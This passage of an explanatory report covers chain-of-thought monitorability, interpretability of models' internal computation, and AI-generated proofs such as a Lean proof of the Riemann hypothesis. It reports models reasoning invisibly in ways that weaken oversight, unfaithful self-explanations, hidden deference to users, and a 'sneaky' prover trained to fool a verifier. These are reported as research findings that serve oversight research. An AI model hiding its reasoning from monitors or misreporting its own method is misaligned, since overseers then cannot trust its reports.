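A more basic change is that models can solve harder problems than before without writing anything down. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), based on its tests of frontier models before release. Monitorability is how well someone watching a model can catch it doing something undesirable. Taylor and colleagues found that many of the properties it depends on are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected.

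In the tests, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems estimated to take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing out any working, according to the Chinese news report *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (凤凰网, 2026). The limit for earlier models was problems estimated to take such a student about six minutes. This bears directly on METR's argument, because when Astra writes out a solution to a ten-minute problem, it may have been able to find the answer without the text.

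OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that base models that predict text better can also reason better without writing out their steps, and that some changes in network design can improve this ability too. Reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can give models more control over what their chains of thought contain. The researchers call both abilities imperfect measures of monitorability, but they expect chains of thought to become harder to monitor as models grow more capable.

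Safety researchers had already said in September that Astra seemed to do less of its reasoning in visible text. Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, points out that OpenAI's chief scientist co-wrote a 2025 paper asking developers to report such changes. Mills (2026), in *AI models are becoming unknowable*, adds that models may be getting safer and harder to monitor at the same time.

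Models probably still need to write a lot to solve the hardest problems. The model that disproved Erdős's conjecture about unit distances used long chains of thought, and a model that needs its written steps to find a proof has to put something useful in them. The steps are most likely to contribute nothing to the answer on problems that the model finds easy, which by now include most of the questions people ask it.

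## Can a model's actual computation be read or reported?

A model's written reasoning can omit what determined its answer, so some researchers study the network's internal activity instead. Others train models to describe that activity accurately. By studying internal activity, researchers have explained almost all of the computation in very small networks, but only part of it in large ones.

### A network that adds on a circle

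In modular addition, numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. If the numbers run from 0 to 112, then 60 + 90 is 37, because 150 − 113 = 37. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible sums in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*. It quickly memorised them but got most other sums wrong. After about 10,000 passes through the data, its accuracy on the other sums rose to nearly 100 per cent.

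The researchers found that the network adds by rotating. It turns each number n into an angle wn, where w = 2πk/113 for some whole number k, and represents the angle by its sine and cosine. It then combines the two inputs using identities from school trigonometry:

cos w(a + b) = cos wa · cos wb − sin wa · sin wb,

sin w(a + b) = sin wa · cos wb + cos wa · sin wb.

From these it gives every possible answer c a score based on

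cos w(a + b − c) = cos w(a + b) · cos wc + sin w(a + b) · sin wc.

This is 1 when c is the right answer, since going all the way round the circle changes nothing.

With k = 14, the number 60 becomes an angle of 156° and 90 becomes 54°. They add up to 210°, which is also the angle for 37. But the angle for 45 is 207°, so a network that relied on this value of k alone could easily confuse the two. The network uses five values: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. Here are the scores for three possible answers, if all five count equally:

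| Possible answer | Score for k = 14 | Total for all five |
|---|---|---|
| 37 (correct) | 1.000 | 5.00 |
| 38 | 0.712 | −1.97 |
| 45 | 0.998 | 1.40 |

Nobody gave the network any trigonometry. It received the numbers as arbitrary symbols, so it wasn't even told that 60 comes after 59.

The sines and cosines are visible in the network's parameters. It represents the numbers using only six of the 56 possible frequencies (values of k) to a significant degree, and its later parts use five of those six. Of its 512 neurons, 433 closely follow a simple formula in a single frequency. These patterns alone would be weak evidence of how the network computes its answers, because a network can represent something without using it. So Nanda and colleagues replaced the 433 neurons with their formulas, and accuracy stayed the same. Removing any of the five frequencies from the final scores made the network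 clearly worse. Removing everything except those five reduced its loss by 70 per cent, so the rest was mostly noise.

The circuit (the group of parts that carries out the calculation) also formed gradually, between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes through the data, while the network still performed poorly on new sums. Anyone who looked only at its answers would have concluded that it was still memorising.

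*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) notes that networks trained with different settings can use different mechanisms for addition. A mechanism can also look messy because researchers describe it in the wrong terms. Networks trained on modular multiplication seemed to use nearly every frequency at once, until *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) analysed them with a transform suited to multiplication. The networks multiply by adding exponents. For example, when numbers wrap around at 7, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so 2 × 6 is 3⁵, which is 5.

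### How Claude adds 36 and 59

Nanda and colleagues note that their analysis took a lot of manual work and that larger models use many more circuits. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) reports that Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, uses two paths at once when it adds 36 and 59. One estimates that the answer is near 92. The other uses only the last digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the answer ends in 5. Together they give 95, the number nearest to 92 that ends in 5.

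When the researchers asked Claude how it got 95, it answered that it had added the ones, "carried the 1" and then added the tens. They checked the internal activity in this conversation too, and found that the same two paths had produced the answer.

They traced the paths with attribution graphs, a method that Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) explain in *Circuit Tracing*:

1. A single neuron in a language model usually does several unrelated jobs. The researchers therefore train a substitute for the neuron layers, built from up to 30 million "features", of which only a few are active at a time. Many features respond to something a person can name, such as a number ending in 6.
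2. For one particular prompt, they add an error term for whatever the substitute gets wrong. They also hold the model's attention, the part that moves information between words, at its original values. The substitute now gives exactly the same output as the model.
3. With attention fixed, the input to each feature is a simple sum. Feature s contributes its activity times the weight connecting it to feature t, or a_s · w_st. These contributions are the arrows in the graph.
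4. A program removes the least important features. This typically shrinks the graph tenfold and loses about a fifth of the explained behaviour. People then name the remaining features and group them by hand.

The resulting graph is a hypothesis about the original model, so the researchers test it by changing features in that model. When they reversed the features for a final 6, Claude confidently answered 98, as if both numbers had ended in 9. Reversing the features for a final 9 gave 91, not the 92 expected by the same logic. The graph was therefore roughly right but missed something.

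The feature for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" is also active in text that doesn't look like arithmetic. In a list of references, for example, Claude used it to predict that volume 36 of the journal *Polymer* came out in 1995, which is 36 years after 1959. When the researchers replaced it with the feature for "ends in 9 plus ends in 9", the prediction changed to 1998.

Graphs also showed two-step reasoning. Asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, Claude internally represented Texas before answering "Austin". When the researchers replaced the features for Texas with those for California, it answered "Sacramento". The small models in the imaginary world of Glimmerhold usually failed to chain facts like this without writing down the intermediate step. But Claude's graph also showed a direct link from Dallas to Austin, so Claude was using a shortcut alongside the two steps.

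The method leaves a lot unexplained. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and their published examples come from these successes. Even in those cases, they found only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved. The graphs show what information moved from one word to another, but not why the model moved it. Without the error terms, the best substitute for a smaller model matched that model's next-token prediction in only half of a set of test cases.

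### Why Claude said it carried the 1

Lindsey and colleagues suggest that Claude learned to add and learned to explain addition in separate ways. A network that can add is better at predicting the next token in tables, references and sums, so training built circuits for adding, using whatever method worked. People explain their addition by describing carrying, so training also taught Claude to describe carrying, without ever comparing that explanation with the circuits.

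Ana wrote out a long multiplication that she hadn't used, but she knew how she had really got her answer. The experiment gives no sign that Claude had access to its own method. If the training text had often described adding by combining a rough estimate with the last digit, Claude might have given that explanation, and it would have been correct only by coincidence.

### Planting a concept and asking about it

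To rule out such coincidences, *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) requires that a self-report depend on the internal state it describes, so that changing the state changes the report. This dependence must also be internal, rather than passing through the model's own output. A model fails this requirement if it infers that it is thinking about the sea from the fact that it keeps writing about the sea.

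Lindsey's main experiment tested whether Claude could detect and identify a concept added to its internal activity. To get a pattern for "dust", for example, he recorded Claude's activity on the prompt "Tell me about dust" and subtracted its average activity for other words. He then told Claude that he might inject a thought, added the pattern to its activity, and asked whether it detected an injected thought and what the thought was about. A trial counted as a success only if Claude reported an injected thought before mentioning the concept, and then identified the concept correctly.

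Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20 per cent of trials when the injection had the best strength and was made about two-thirds of the way through the network. In 100 trials without an injection, it never claimed to detect one. Since the question was open-ended, lucky guesses should be rare. Lindsey also tested several less interesting explanations:

| Possible explanation | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
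| Injections make Claude say yes to anything | Inject concepts during unrelated questions that it normally answers with no | No increase in yes answers |
| Claude says yes to get a chance to mention the concept | Invite it to discuss a concept of its choice if it detects nothing | It still detected 18% |
| Any disturbance will do | Inject random patterns | Detected in 9 of 100 trials, and only at much greater strength |

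In one failed trial, after the concept "ocean" was injected, Claude said that it detected nothing and that "the ocean remains calm and undisturbed". The concept had clearly affected its wording, even though Claude didn't report it. Even in successful trials, Claude often described how the thought felt, and Lindsey warns that it may have made those details up.

In another experiment, he inserted the word "bread" into Claude's reply where it made no sense. When asked, Claude said the word was an accident. But if he had injected the pattern for "bread" beforehand, Claude tended to accept the word as intended. So its answer depended on its earlier internal activity, not just on the visible text. A model can also claim, perhaps sincerely, that it made a choice that a researcher made for it.

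Later papers support the basic result but dispute what it means. Macar, Yang and colleagues, in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, also found moderate detection rates with no false alarms, and concluded that the ability comes largely from training after pretraining. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) kept the visible text fixed while moving the injection, and found that the reports followed the injection. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) objects that earlier controls matched the size of the disturbance but not how much it disrupted the model. A model might therefore detect that something is wrong without identifying what it is.

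Other tests of self-knowledge have given conflicting results. Van Duijn and colleagues cite one in which a model trained to predict its own behaviour seemed to use information that its past behaviour alone didn't provide. In another, models' judgements of whether sentences were grammatical matched their own probabilities no better than other models' probabilities. Detecting a planted concept is also much simpler than describing a calculation. To explain accurately how it added 36 and 59, a model would have to report which concepts were active, how they combined and which of them affected the result.

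### Training a model to explain itself

If accurate self-reports are rare because training never rewards them, one solution is to reward them. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) used experiments to find the correct explanations for training. In one task, they gave Qwen3-8B multiple-choice questions that ended with a hint such as "Hint: A", then removed the hint to see whether the answer changed. A copy of the model learned to predict whether it would. In a second task, the copy had to predict what would happen if the researchers replaced part of the model's internal activity with activity from another prompt.

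To find out whether a model has an advantage in explaining itself, they also trained a different model, Llama-3.1-8B, to explain Qwen. The table shows how often each gave exactly the right prediction:

| Model explaining Qwen3-8B | Removing the hint | Replacing internal activity |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, trained to explain | 83.4% | 64.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained to explain | 58.1% | 54.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, without this training | 8.9% | 5.0% |

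The untrained model's scores may understate its ability. Only 8.6 per cent of its predictions were that removing the hint would change the answer. Predicting no change must often have been right, so the model probably lost some points for how it phrased its answers. Llama is the fairer comparison, and Qwen scored 25 points higher than Llama on hints and 10 points higher on internal activity.

This advantage may come from the explainer representing things in the same way as the model it explains, rather than from introspection. In a third task, models described what features inside Llama-3.1-8B respond to, such as names of cities. Llama-3.1-8B scored 76.2 out of 100 for explaining its own features, and its close relative Llama-3-8B scored 77.0 for explaining them, which is not a significant difference. The much larger Llama-3.1-70B scored 63.9, but its score rose to 74.1 after the researchers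 trained a translation between its internal activity and that of Llama-3.1-8B.

Copying the description of the most similar feature in the training data scored 58.5, so simple lookup doesn't account for these results. In a test, the trained explainer's descriptions predicted when a feature is active slightly better than the descriptions it learned from. Many of those earlier descriptions contained errors, so this result resembles that of the students that outperformed their weak teachers.

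### Rewarding reasoning that predicts behaviour

Li and colleagues trained models to answer questions about themselves. Hase and Potts (2026) instead tried to make the ordinary chain of thought more accurate, in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*. Their method also plants hints, called cues. The model answers a question with the cue, and a second model reads its reasoning and predicts what it would have answered without the cue. The reasoning counts as faithful if the prediction is right. Otherwise, the first model rewrites its reasoning until the prediction succeeds, up to ten times. Training then favours the faithful versions over the unfaithful ones.

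In one example, a user asks whether it was wrong to eat her husband's last donut and adds that she thinks it wasn't. GPT-OSS-120B answers that it was wrong if she leaves out her opinion, but that it wasn't if she includes it. Before the training, the model's reasoning described eating the donut as a minor matter and didn't mention that her view had changed the answer. After the training, the model wrote that it would normally answer yes but would adjust its answer to match hers. The training made the model more open about deferring to users, but wasn't meant to stop it from deferring.

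A model could game a test like this by always blaming the cue. Hase and Potts therefore score the second model by

√(share of influenced answers caught × share of uninfluenced answers cleared).

A model that always or never answers "influenced" scores zero. For GPT-OSS-120B, the score rose by 31 to 48 points on four sets of questions. On one set, the share of influenced answers caught rose from 12 to 87 per cent, with false alarms below 3 per cent. A version of the second model that was given the answers but not the reasoning hardly improved, so the gain came from the reasoning text.

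The improvement carried over to similar new cues, but not much further. Qwen3-235B's score rose from 34 to 72 with cues in favour of an option, but only from 53 to 57 with cues against one, such as marking it as incorrect. Hase and Potts also tried general changes to the question, such as replacing "most" with "least". Training on these changes improved predictions by about two points, and on two of the four sets of questions the model's answers had simply become easier to predict without the reasoning. Training on cues didn't help with these general changes, so the models hadn't learned a broad habit of reporting their reasons.

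Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, put such methods into a common framework. Ordinary training scores one answer at a time. They propose adding a score, φ, for how well several answers fit together:

maximise L(θ) + λ · E[φ(x₁, y₁, …, xₙ, yₙ)].

Here L(θ) is the usual training objective for a model with parameters θ, the x's are related prompts, the y's are the model's answers, and λ sets the weight given to consistency. If one prompt asks the model to describe its behaviour and the others elicit that behaviour, φ rewards an accurate description.

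The paper presents no new experiments, and Pres and colleagues acknowledge a loophole in the approach, which is that a model can avoid contradicting itself by saying very little. A model can also become consistent by changing its behaviour to fit its description. They see this as useful when the description is better than the behaviour, as when a model claims to be unbiased and then learns to be. But if a model learned to carry the 1 because it had said it did, its explanation would become true of its new method, and we would know no more about the old one.

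### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, so it had no human explanations to repeat. In a 2025 *PNAS* study, Lisa Schut and colleagues searched its network for ideas that human players lack, then tried to teach those ideas to four grandmasters.

They started with positions where AlphaZero preferred one line of play to another. Write z⁺ for the network's activity on the preferred line and z⁻ for its activity on the rejected one. They searched for a direction v, with as few non-zero entries as possible, such that

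v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

in all the examples. Such a direction may represent an idea that makes the preferred line attractive, though it could also be a familiar one, like keeping the king safe. So they kept directions that were easier to build from AlphaZero's games than from human ones. They also checked whether an idea was teachable by training a weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated it. If the weaker version then chose better moves in new positions of the same kind, the idea passed.

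The grandmasters solved puzzles based on these ideas, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new puzzles based on the same ideas. All four found AlphaZero's moves more often the second time, though some improved much more than others. The size of the effect is very uncertain because there were only four players and each had few puzzles. On a test of 12 puzzles, for instance, one more correct answer raises the score by about eight percentage points. Some of the gain could also come from getting used to this kind of puzzle.

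The grandmasters learned from examples rather than descriptions. Their improvement suggests that people can learn something from AlphaZero's network, but not that anyone can put it into words or that the players' version of an idea matches the network's.

### What would confirm an explanation?

Claude's explanation that it carries the 1 would probably pass a test based on predicting behaviour, because a reader who believed it would correctly expect Claude to answer 96 to 37 + 59. Telling apart two methods that give the same answers requires intervening inside the network. Reversing the features for a final 6 changed only the last digit of Claude's answer, as expected under the two-path account.

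*Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) proposes a different internal check to test whether a model uses the same computation to make a decision and to report on it. Nobody needs to interpret the report for this check, but it wouldn't be enough by itself, since a report could draw on the right computation and still describe it badly.

The methods that explain the most have the smallest reach:

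| Method | Largest system explained | What researchers learn | How they check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse-engineering a whole network | A one-layer transformer | Nearly the whole method for one task | Remove parts or replace them with formulas |
| Attribution graphs | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Part of the computation behind one token | Change features in the original model |
| Concept injection | Claude Opus 4.1 | Whether the model can report a planted concept | Compare the report with what they planted |
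| Training to explain | Models with 8 billion parameters | What a feature responds to, or what a change would do | Compare with activity or rerun with the change |
| Counterfactual simulation training | Qwen3-235B | Whether a cue changed the answer | Rerun the question without the cue |
| Extracting concepts | AlphaZero | Strategic ideas, shown by example | See whether learners choose better moves |

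How much someone needs to know about a model's computation depends on why they are asking. A doctor who wants to know whether a colleague's opinion swayed a model's diagnosis can rerun the case without the opinion and see if the diagnosis changes. But to predict whether the model will fail on an unusual patient, the doctor may need to know its method, because two methods that agree on every ordinary case can differ on a rare one.

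Long solutions are harder for every method that examines a model's internals. An attribution graph covers one token, and Olmo's reasoning models wrote more than 10,000 tokens per attempt during practice. Tracing one full attempt would therefore take more than 10,000 graphs. At the success rate that Lindsey and colleagues report, about three-quarters of those graphs would give no satisfying insight.

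## Can people understand solutions that no person found?

A reader can understand a proof without knowing how its author found it. Similarly, people may be able to follow a model's solution even if nobody can trace the computation that produced it. The hardest test of this so far is the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge released on November 20, 2026, in a form that almost nobody can read.

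### Seventeen million lines

Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found the proof with Claude. It covers the zeta function and a family of related functions. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, counts 175,187 files and about 17 million lines of Lean. Jay (2026), in *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行*, reports that this is seven times the size of Mathlib, Lean's main library, and that only one file contained any comments. Alpöge published no paper explaining the argument.

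Alpöge guided Claude for months, whereas most of OpenAI's October results came from a single prompt, according to a Quanta Magazine report summarised in *No. 035* (Torres, 2026). He says he chose the direction, which adapts an existing argument for an easier relative of the hypothesis. But he wrote that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in *After the heroes*, McBurnett, 2026). He admits that he hasn't mastered much of the mathematics in the later parts of the work, so even the person who guided it can't yet fully explain it.

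He first said that a written version of the proof was more than 250,000 pages long and that it would be inappropriate to post it. Three days later he called that number a "joke" and said the real length was about 60,000 pages, according to Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*. He added that he had made the proof long on purpose, since he couldn't produce anything readable anyway, and that most of it was probably unnecessary.

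He was right about that. On November 25, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic posted a rewritten Lean proof, again made with Claude. A readable edition has about 300,000 lines of code, plus documentation, and a compact edition has about 76,000. Jay scales down from 250,000 pages to estimate that the compact edition corresponds to fewer than 1,300 pages of ordinary mathematics. Starting from 60,000 pages instead gives about 310. Both estimates are unreliable because a line of the compact edition probably contains more mathematics than a line of the original.

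Length is also a poor guide to how hard a proof is to understand. Volunteers who mapped the original found that its final argument needed only 6.6 per cent of the code. The rest provided the tools for it, including many established theories that nobody had yet put into Lean. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* reports that Claude also wrote 13 million lines to formalize that theorem's proof, which number theorists have understood since the 1990s.

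### Four checks

Eight days before the release, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London had posted four questions to ask about any AI-written proof in Lean. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) answered them for Alpöge's proof within a day:

1. Is the formal statement correct? Mathlib already had one, which Loeffler and Stoll (2025) describe in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*. It says that if ζ(s) = 0, then the real part of s is ½, unless s is 1 or one of the known zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on. Experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it.
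2. Does the code compile? Dozens of people compiled it without errors and got the same output.
3. Does the code prove that statement? A huge library could redefine the zeta function somewhere, perhaps by accident, and make the theorem trivial. Volunteers therefore wrote a separate file that states the hypothesis using only Mathlib. Two independent programs confirmed that Alpöge's theorem is the same statement.
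4. Is the proof valid, or does it exploit a bug in Lean? Several checkers accepted it, written by different people in different programming languages. Two of them come with formal proofs that they can't accept a false proof, provided that standard set theory is sound.

In *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, Sutherland (2026) confirmed that the Mathlib files were byte-for-byte identical to the official ones and that the proof assumes only Lean's three standard axioms. Rubinstein ran his own checks at the University of Waterloo, where one program checked the 1,484,729 definitions and theorems on which the result depends. The same program took about 28 minutes when Sutherland ran it. A person spending one minute on each item would need about 12 years of full-time work.

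The proof is therefore correct, and mathematicians have better grounds for saying so than they have for most published theorems. Readability doesn't guarantee that a proof is correct. On the day Alpöge released his proof, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page draft proof of the same result that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. According to Torres, Vakil added about eight hours later that several people had used AI models to find problems in the draft.

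### Knowing that it is true and knowing why

None of the four questions is about why the hypothesis is true. A much smaller theorem shows the difference between knowing that a statement is true and knowing why. For every whole number n, n³ − n is divisible by 6. We can prove this by checking n = 0 to 5, because only the remainder of n after division by 6 matters. The results are 0, 0, 6, 24, 60 and 120, all divisible by 6.

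Another way is to write n³ − n as (n − 1) × n × (n + 1). Among any three whole numbers in a row, one is divisible by 3 and at least one is even, so their product is divisible by 6. Both proofs are complete, but someone who has read the second can work out that the product of four whole numbers in a row is always divisible by 24, which the list of six results wouldn't help them see.

For the Riemann hypothesis, people already understand part of the reason. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an illustrated guide, explains that the argument compares the primes with their expected average behaviour. One such comparison is

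G(y) = Σ Λ(n)(y/n − 1) − y log y + (1 + γ)y.

The sum runs over the whole numbers n up to y. Λ(n) is log p if n is a power of a prime p, and 0 otherwise. The constant γ is about 0.577. If the hypothesis is true, G(y) stays within about 0.046√y of 1.838. For example, G(10) is about 1.861, which differs from 1.838 by 0.023, within the limit of 0.146 for y = 10.

A zero with a real part θ above ½ would make G swing up and down by roughly y^θ, much as it would add to the error in the count of primes. The proof rules out such zeros in three steps:

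1. It shows that certain combinations of sums like G never rise much above √x anywhere in a range from Y to Y^(3/2), and it finds such ranges for arbitrarily large Y.
2. A zero to the right of ½ would push the sums above that limit somewhere in these ranges, so there are no such zeros.
3. The zeros are symmetric about the line at ½, so there are none to its left either.

The guide describes steps 2 and 3 as well understood, and volunteers have checked by machine that they follow from step 1. Nearly all the difficulty is in step 1, which uses chains of theta lifts, operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another. Each chain has about √x lifts, or about a million when x = 10¹². Alpöge says that Claude suggested this length.

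Until people can follow step 1, they have proof that the theorem is true but only a partial explanation of why. McBurnett quotes Buzzard as saying, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true."

A written version doesn't always solve this problem. Torres describes a paper in which Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen show that the Lean proof released with OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result doesn't correspond to the written proof. The Lean check therefore supports the theorem but not the written proof. Someone who studies the written proof may be learning a different argument, which Lean hasn't checked and which could contain errors.

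### Results that people have digested

People understood some other AI results much faster. One concerns 3SUM, the problem of deciding whether any three numbers in a list of n add up to zero. Simple methods take about n² steps, and computer scientists had long assumed that no method could get the exponent below 2. They had also assumed that the exponent could not go below 3 for finding the shortest routes between all pairs of places in a network.

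In October 2026, *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* refuted both assumptions, with exponents of 1.9992 for 3SUM and 2.9995 for APSP. An internal Anthropic model had produced the proof. Alman and Vassilevska Williams then simplified and strengthened it, which would have been very hard to do without understanding it.

Most of this result's value comes from understanding it. Ignoring constants, the new exponent for 3SUM saves less than 2 per cent of the steps on a list of a billion numbers, and the list would need about 10³⁷⁶ numbers for the work to be halved. But researchers who understand the method may be able to lower the exponent further. They can also re-examine the many other problems they had thought were hard because they thought 3SUM was.

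The second case is the Jacobian conjecture, which was that a map built from polynomials is reversible as a whole if it is reversible close to every point. For example, the map that sends (x, y) to (x, y + x²) is reversible as a whole, because the map that sends (u, v) to (u, v − u²) undoes it. Anthropic's Fable found a counterexample to the conjecture in three dimensions, as Weinreich (2026) recounts in *The Crisis of AI-Generated Mathematics*. A reader can easily check it by hand, by confirming that a certain determinant is never zero and that the map sends two different points to the same place. It is much harder to see where the counterexample came from.

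Terence Tao posted what he called a "digestion" of it on his blog. Weinreich objects that, by Tao's own account, the digestion reports thoughts that an AI generated. Weinreich compares this to a novice who plays two chess grandmasters at once and passes each one's moves to the other. The novice is sure of a win or two draws, but nobody would call that good chess.

The comparison fits someone who repeats an explanation without following it, but not a reader who works through Tao's post, checks it against the counterexample and then uses the idea on another problem. Weinreich argues more convincingly that mathematicians come to understand a proof by writing it up themselves, as Alman and Vassilevska Williams did with the 3SUM proof. People who let a model write every explanation might understand less than they think.

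The Riemann proof may be harder to understand than the results in these two cases. A counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture consists of a few polynomials, whereas the number theorist Filippo Nuccio says Alpöge's argument draws on most of the number theory of the past 50 years.

### Euclid, proved again

Some of the difficulty may come from how models build proofs rather than from the mathematics. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested this on familiar material in *AI has its own style in mathematical proving*. They had models prove all 465 propositions of Euclid's *Elements*, the ancient Greek textbook of geometry and number theory. Claude Opus 4.6 did this three times, and Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did it once each. Each proof could cite only Euclid's definitions, his basic assumptions and earlier propositions. They compared each proof's citations with those in Thomas Heath's English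 translation.

They measured overlap by dividing the number of items that both proofs cite by the number that at least one cites. If Heath cites three items and a model cites the same three plus five more, the overlap is 3/8, or 0.375. The average overlap was about 0.68 between the runs of Opus, but only 0.37 between Opus and Heath.

About 40 per cent of the models' citations were to definitions and basic assumptions, compared with 13 per cent of Heath's. Li and colleagues call this "building from the ground up". Opus also departed from the human proofs more often on harder propositions. It took a genuinely different route for 10 per cent of the propositions with the shortest human proofs and 69 per cent of those with the longest.

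Much of the gap arises because the models cite more. Opus made about 3,575 citations per run and Heath 1,889, so the overlap would be only about 0.53 even if Opus had cited everything Heath did. In 68 per cent of its proofs, Opus followed Heath's route and differed only in detail, for example by citing an assumption that he left unstated. The models had instructions to list everything they used, which Euclid did not.

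The study also has only one human proof of each proposition. Two people working separately might overlap no more than Opus and Heath do, and three runs of one model should resemble each other anyway. The other models' results show that AI doesn't have a single style. GPT-6 Astra took a different route from Heath for 35 per cent of the propositions, while Fable did so for only 7 per cent.

A test on Euclid can't show how readable a model's research proofs will be. Euclid had already ordered the propositions so that each follows from earlier ones. The models didn't have to decide what to prove along the way, choose among thousands of published results or invent a concept. All 465 propositions have proofs that a student can follow, which may not be true of the theorems that models prove next. The models took different routes more often on harder propositions, which suggests that research proofs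 might differ from human ones even more. However, Li and colleagues measured citations, not how well anyone understood the proofs.

### Is an unreadable proof a proof?

Philosophers disagree about whether people must be able to understand a proof. In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, De Toffoli and Duede argue that proofs must be intelligible and shareable to serve their purpose. A reader who can, in principle, go through a proof alone has a reason to believe the theorem without relying on anyone's word. They acknowledge that mathematicians often trust each other's results in practice, and that ordinary proofs contain gaps and small mistakes. Mathematicians usually defend such proofs by saying they could be formalized, which makes formal proof the ideal. De Toffoli and Duede think the wave of AI-generated formal proofs may lead mathematicians to look for a different ideal.

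One reply is that mathematicians have already accepted a proof too long for anyone to read in full. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a computer to prove that four colours are enough to colour any map so that no neighbouring regions match. Enayat (2026) explains in *Mathematics in the Age of the Reproduction of Intelligence* that anyone could rerun the computer's cases, but nobody could realistically read them all. Most mathematicians accepted the theorem, even though the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued in 1979 that calling this a proof changes what the word means, because part of the evidence comes from something like an experiment.

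This precedent supports accepting the Riemann hypothesis as true. It is a weaker reply to De Toffoli and Duede, because mathematicians understood Appel and Haken's strategy and left only the routine cases to the computer. In Alpöge's proof, the part that people haven't fully understood contains the main ideas. But people can study those ideas one lemma at a time, while a long list of cases may have no deeper explanation to find.

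Ludwig Wittgenstein thought a proof should be "surveyable". According to Enayat, this means that people can recognise the proof and reproduce it as part of their own practice, even if it is long or difficult. A proof can therefore become surveyable as people work on it.

Enayat also discusses Yehuda Rav, who argued in 1999 that a theorem is only a small part of what its proof contains. The proof also contains methods, constructions and connections to other problems, which mathematicians can use elsewhere. Rav imagined a machine that could determine whether any mathematical statement was true but would not give its owners any of these methods. Alpöge's Lean files are more useful than such a machine because they contain the methods, but people still have to extract them.

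Tao avoids the question of what counts as a proof by describing what has to happen to one. In his account, solving a problem has five stages:

1. Someone finds a proof.
2. Someone verifies it.
3. Someone explains it clearly.
4. Other mathematicians digest it, accept it and use it in their own work.
5. The result enters the textbooks with "its right proof rather than its first proof".

AI has greatly accelerated the first two stages, so Tao expects a backlog of proofs at the later ones. In August he warned that a major result might soon have a verified proof that nobody understood well enough to explain. Three months later, the Riemann proof completed stage 2 within a day of its release, but it has not yet completed stage 3.

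Whether someone needs an explanation as well as verification depends on what they want from the theorem. Many published results assume the Riemann hypothesis, and verifying a proof of it would be enough to remove that assumption. A mathematician who wants to use the proof's method on another problem has to wait for an explanation. Part of the dispute is therefore about what "proof" means. Tao agrees with De Toffoli and Duede that people need to understand the argument, and everyone in the dispute can accept that the checks establish the theorem.

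### Training models to write for readers

Developers can train models to write solutions that people find easier to check. The best-known attempt is *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024), from OpenAI. The researchers used school mathematics problems with known answers and set a large model, the prover, against a much smaller one, the verifier:

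1. The verifier learns to tell correct solutions from wrong ones.
2. In its "helpful" role, the prover earns a reward for correct solutions that convince the verifier.
3. In its "sneaky" role, the prover earns a reward for wrong solutions that convince the verifier.
4. The verifier trains on the new solutions, and the game continues.

The verifier became harder to fool, and people with limited time became better at judging the helpful prover's solutions. When the researchers trained a model only to get the right answer, its solutions became harder for people to judge. But the helpful prover gained only about half as much accuracy as that model, a gap that Kirchner and colleagues call the "legibility tax".

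We can avoid this problem by letting a model find a solution in any form, then having a model rewrite it for readers. Sernau's team did something similar with the Riemann proof, and Lean made the rewriting safe. Rubinstein confirmed that the compact edition proves exactly the same five theorems as the original, so the rewriting can't have introduced a mistake.

However, a reader can spot errors in a solution without understanding it. The proof that tries six remainders for n³ − n is easy to check but explains little. Tao warns that a proof can also be written too smoothly. When people write proofs, an apologetic remark or an unusually careful lemma often shows where they struggled, and readers learn to slow down there. AI-written proofs often give too much space to trivial steps and too little to the most original ones. Training a model to please a reader who only wants to check each line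 could make this worse, because the hard steps would look as routine as the easy ones.

### Explaining the Riemann proof

By early December 2026, people had described the outline of Alpöge's proof but had not explained its core. Rubinstein's draft guide, which he wrote with Claude, Codex and Gemini, is the most detailed attempt to explain it in ordinary mathematical language. The draft grew from 164 to 265 pages in a day. It derives the Riemann hypothesis from one main inequality, an upper bound on a weighted sum over powers of primes. It derives that inequality from thirteen further statements in classical terms, none of which it fully proves.

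| Version | Length | Complete? | Written for people? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Lean proof, November 20 | 17 million lines | Yes | No |
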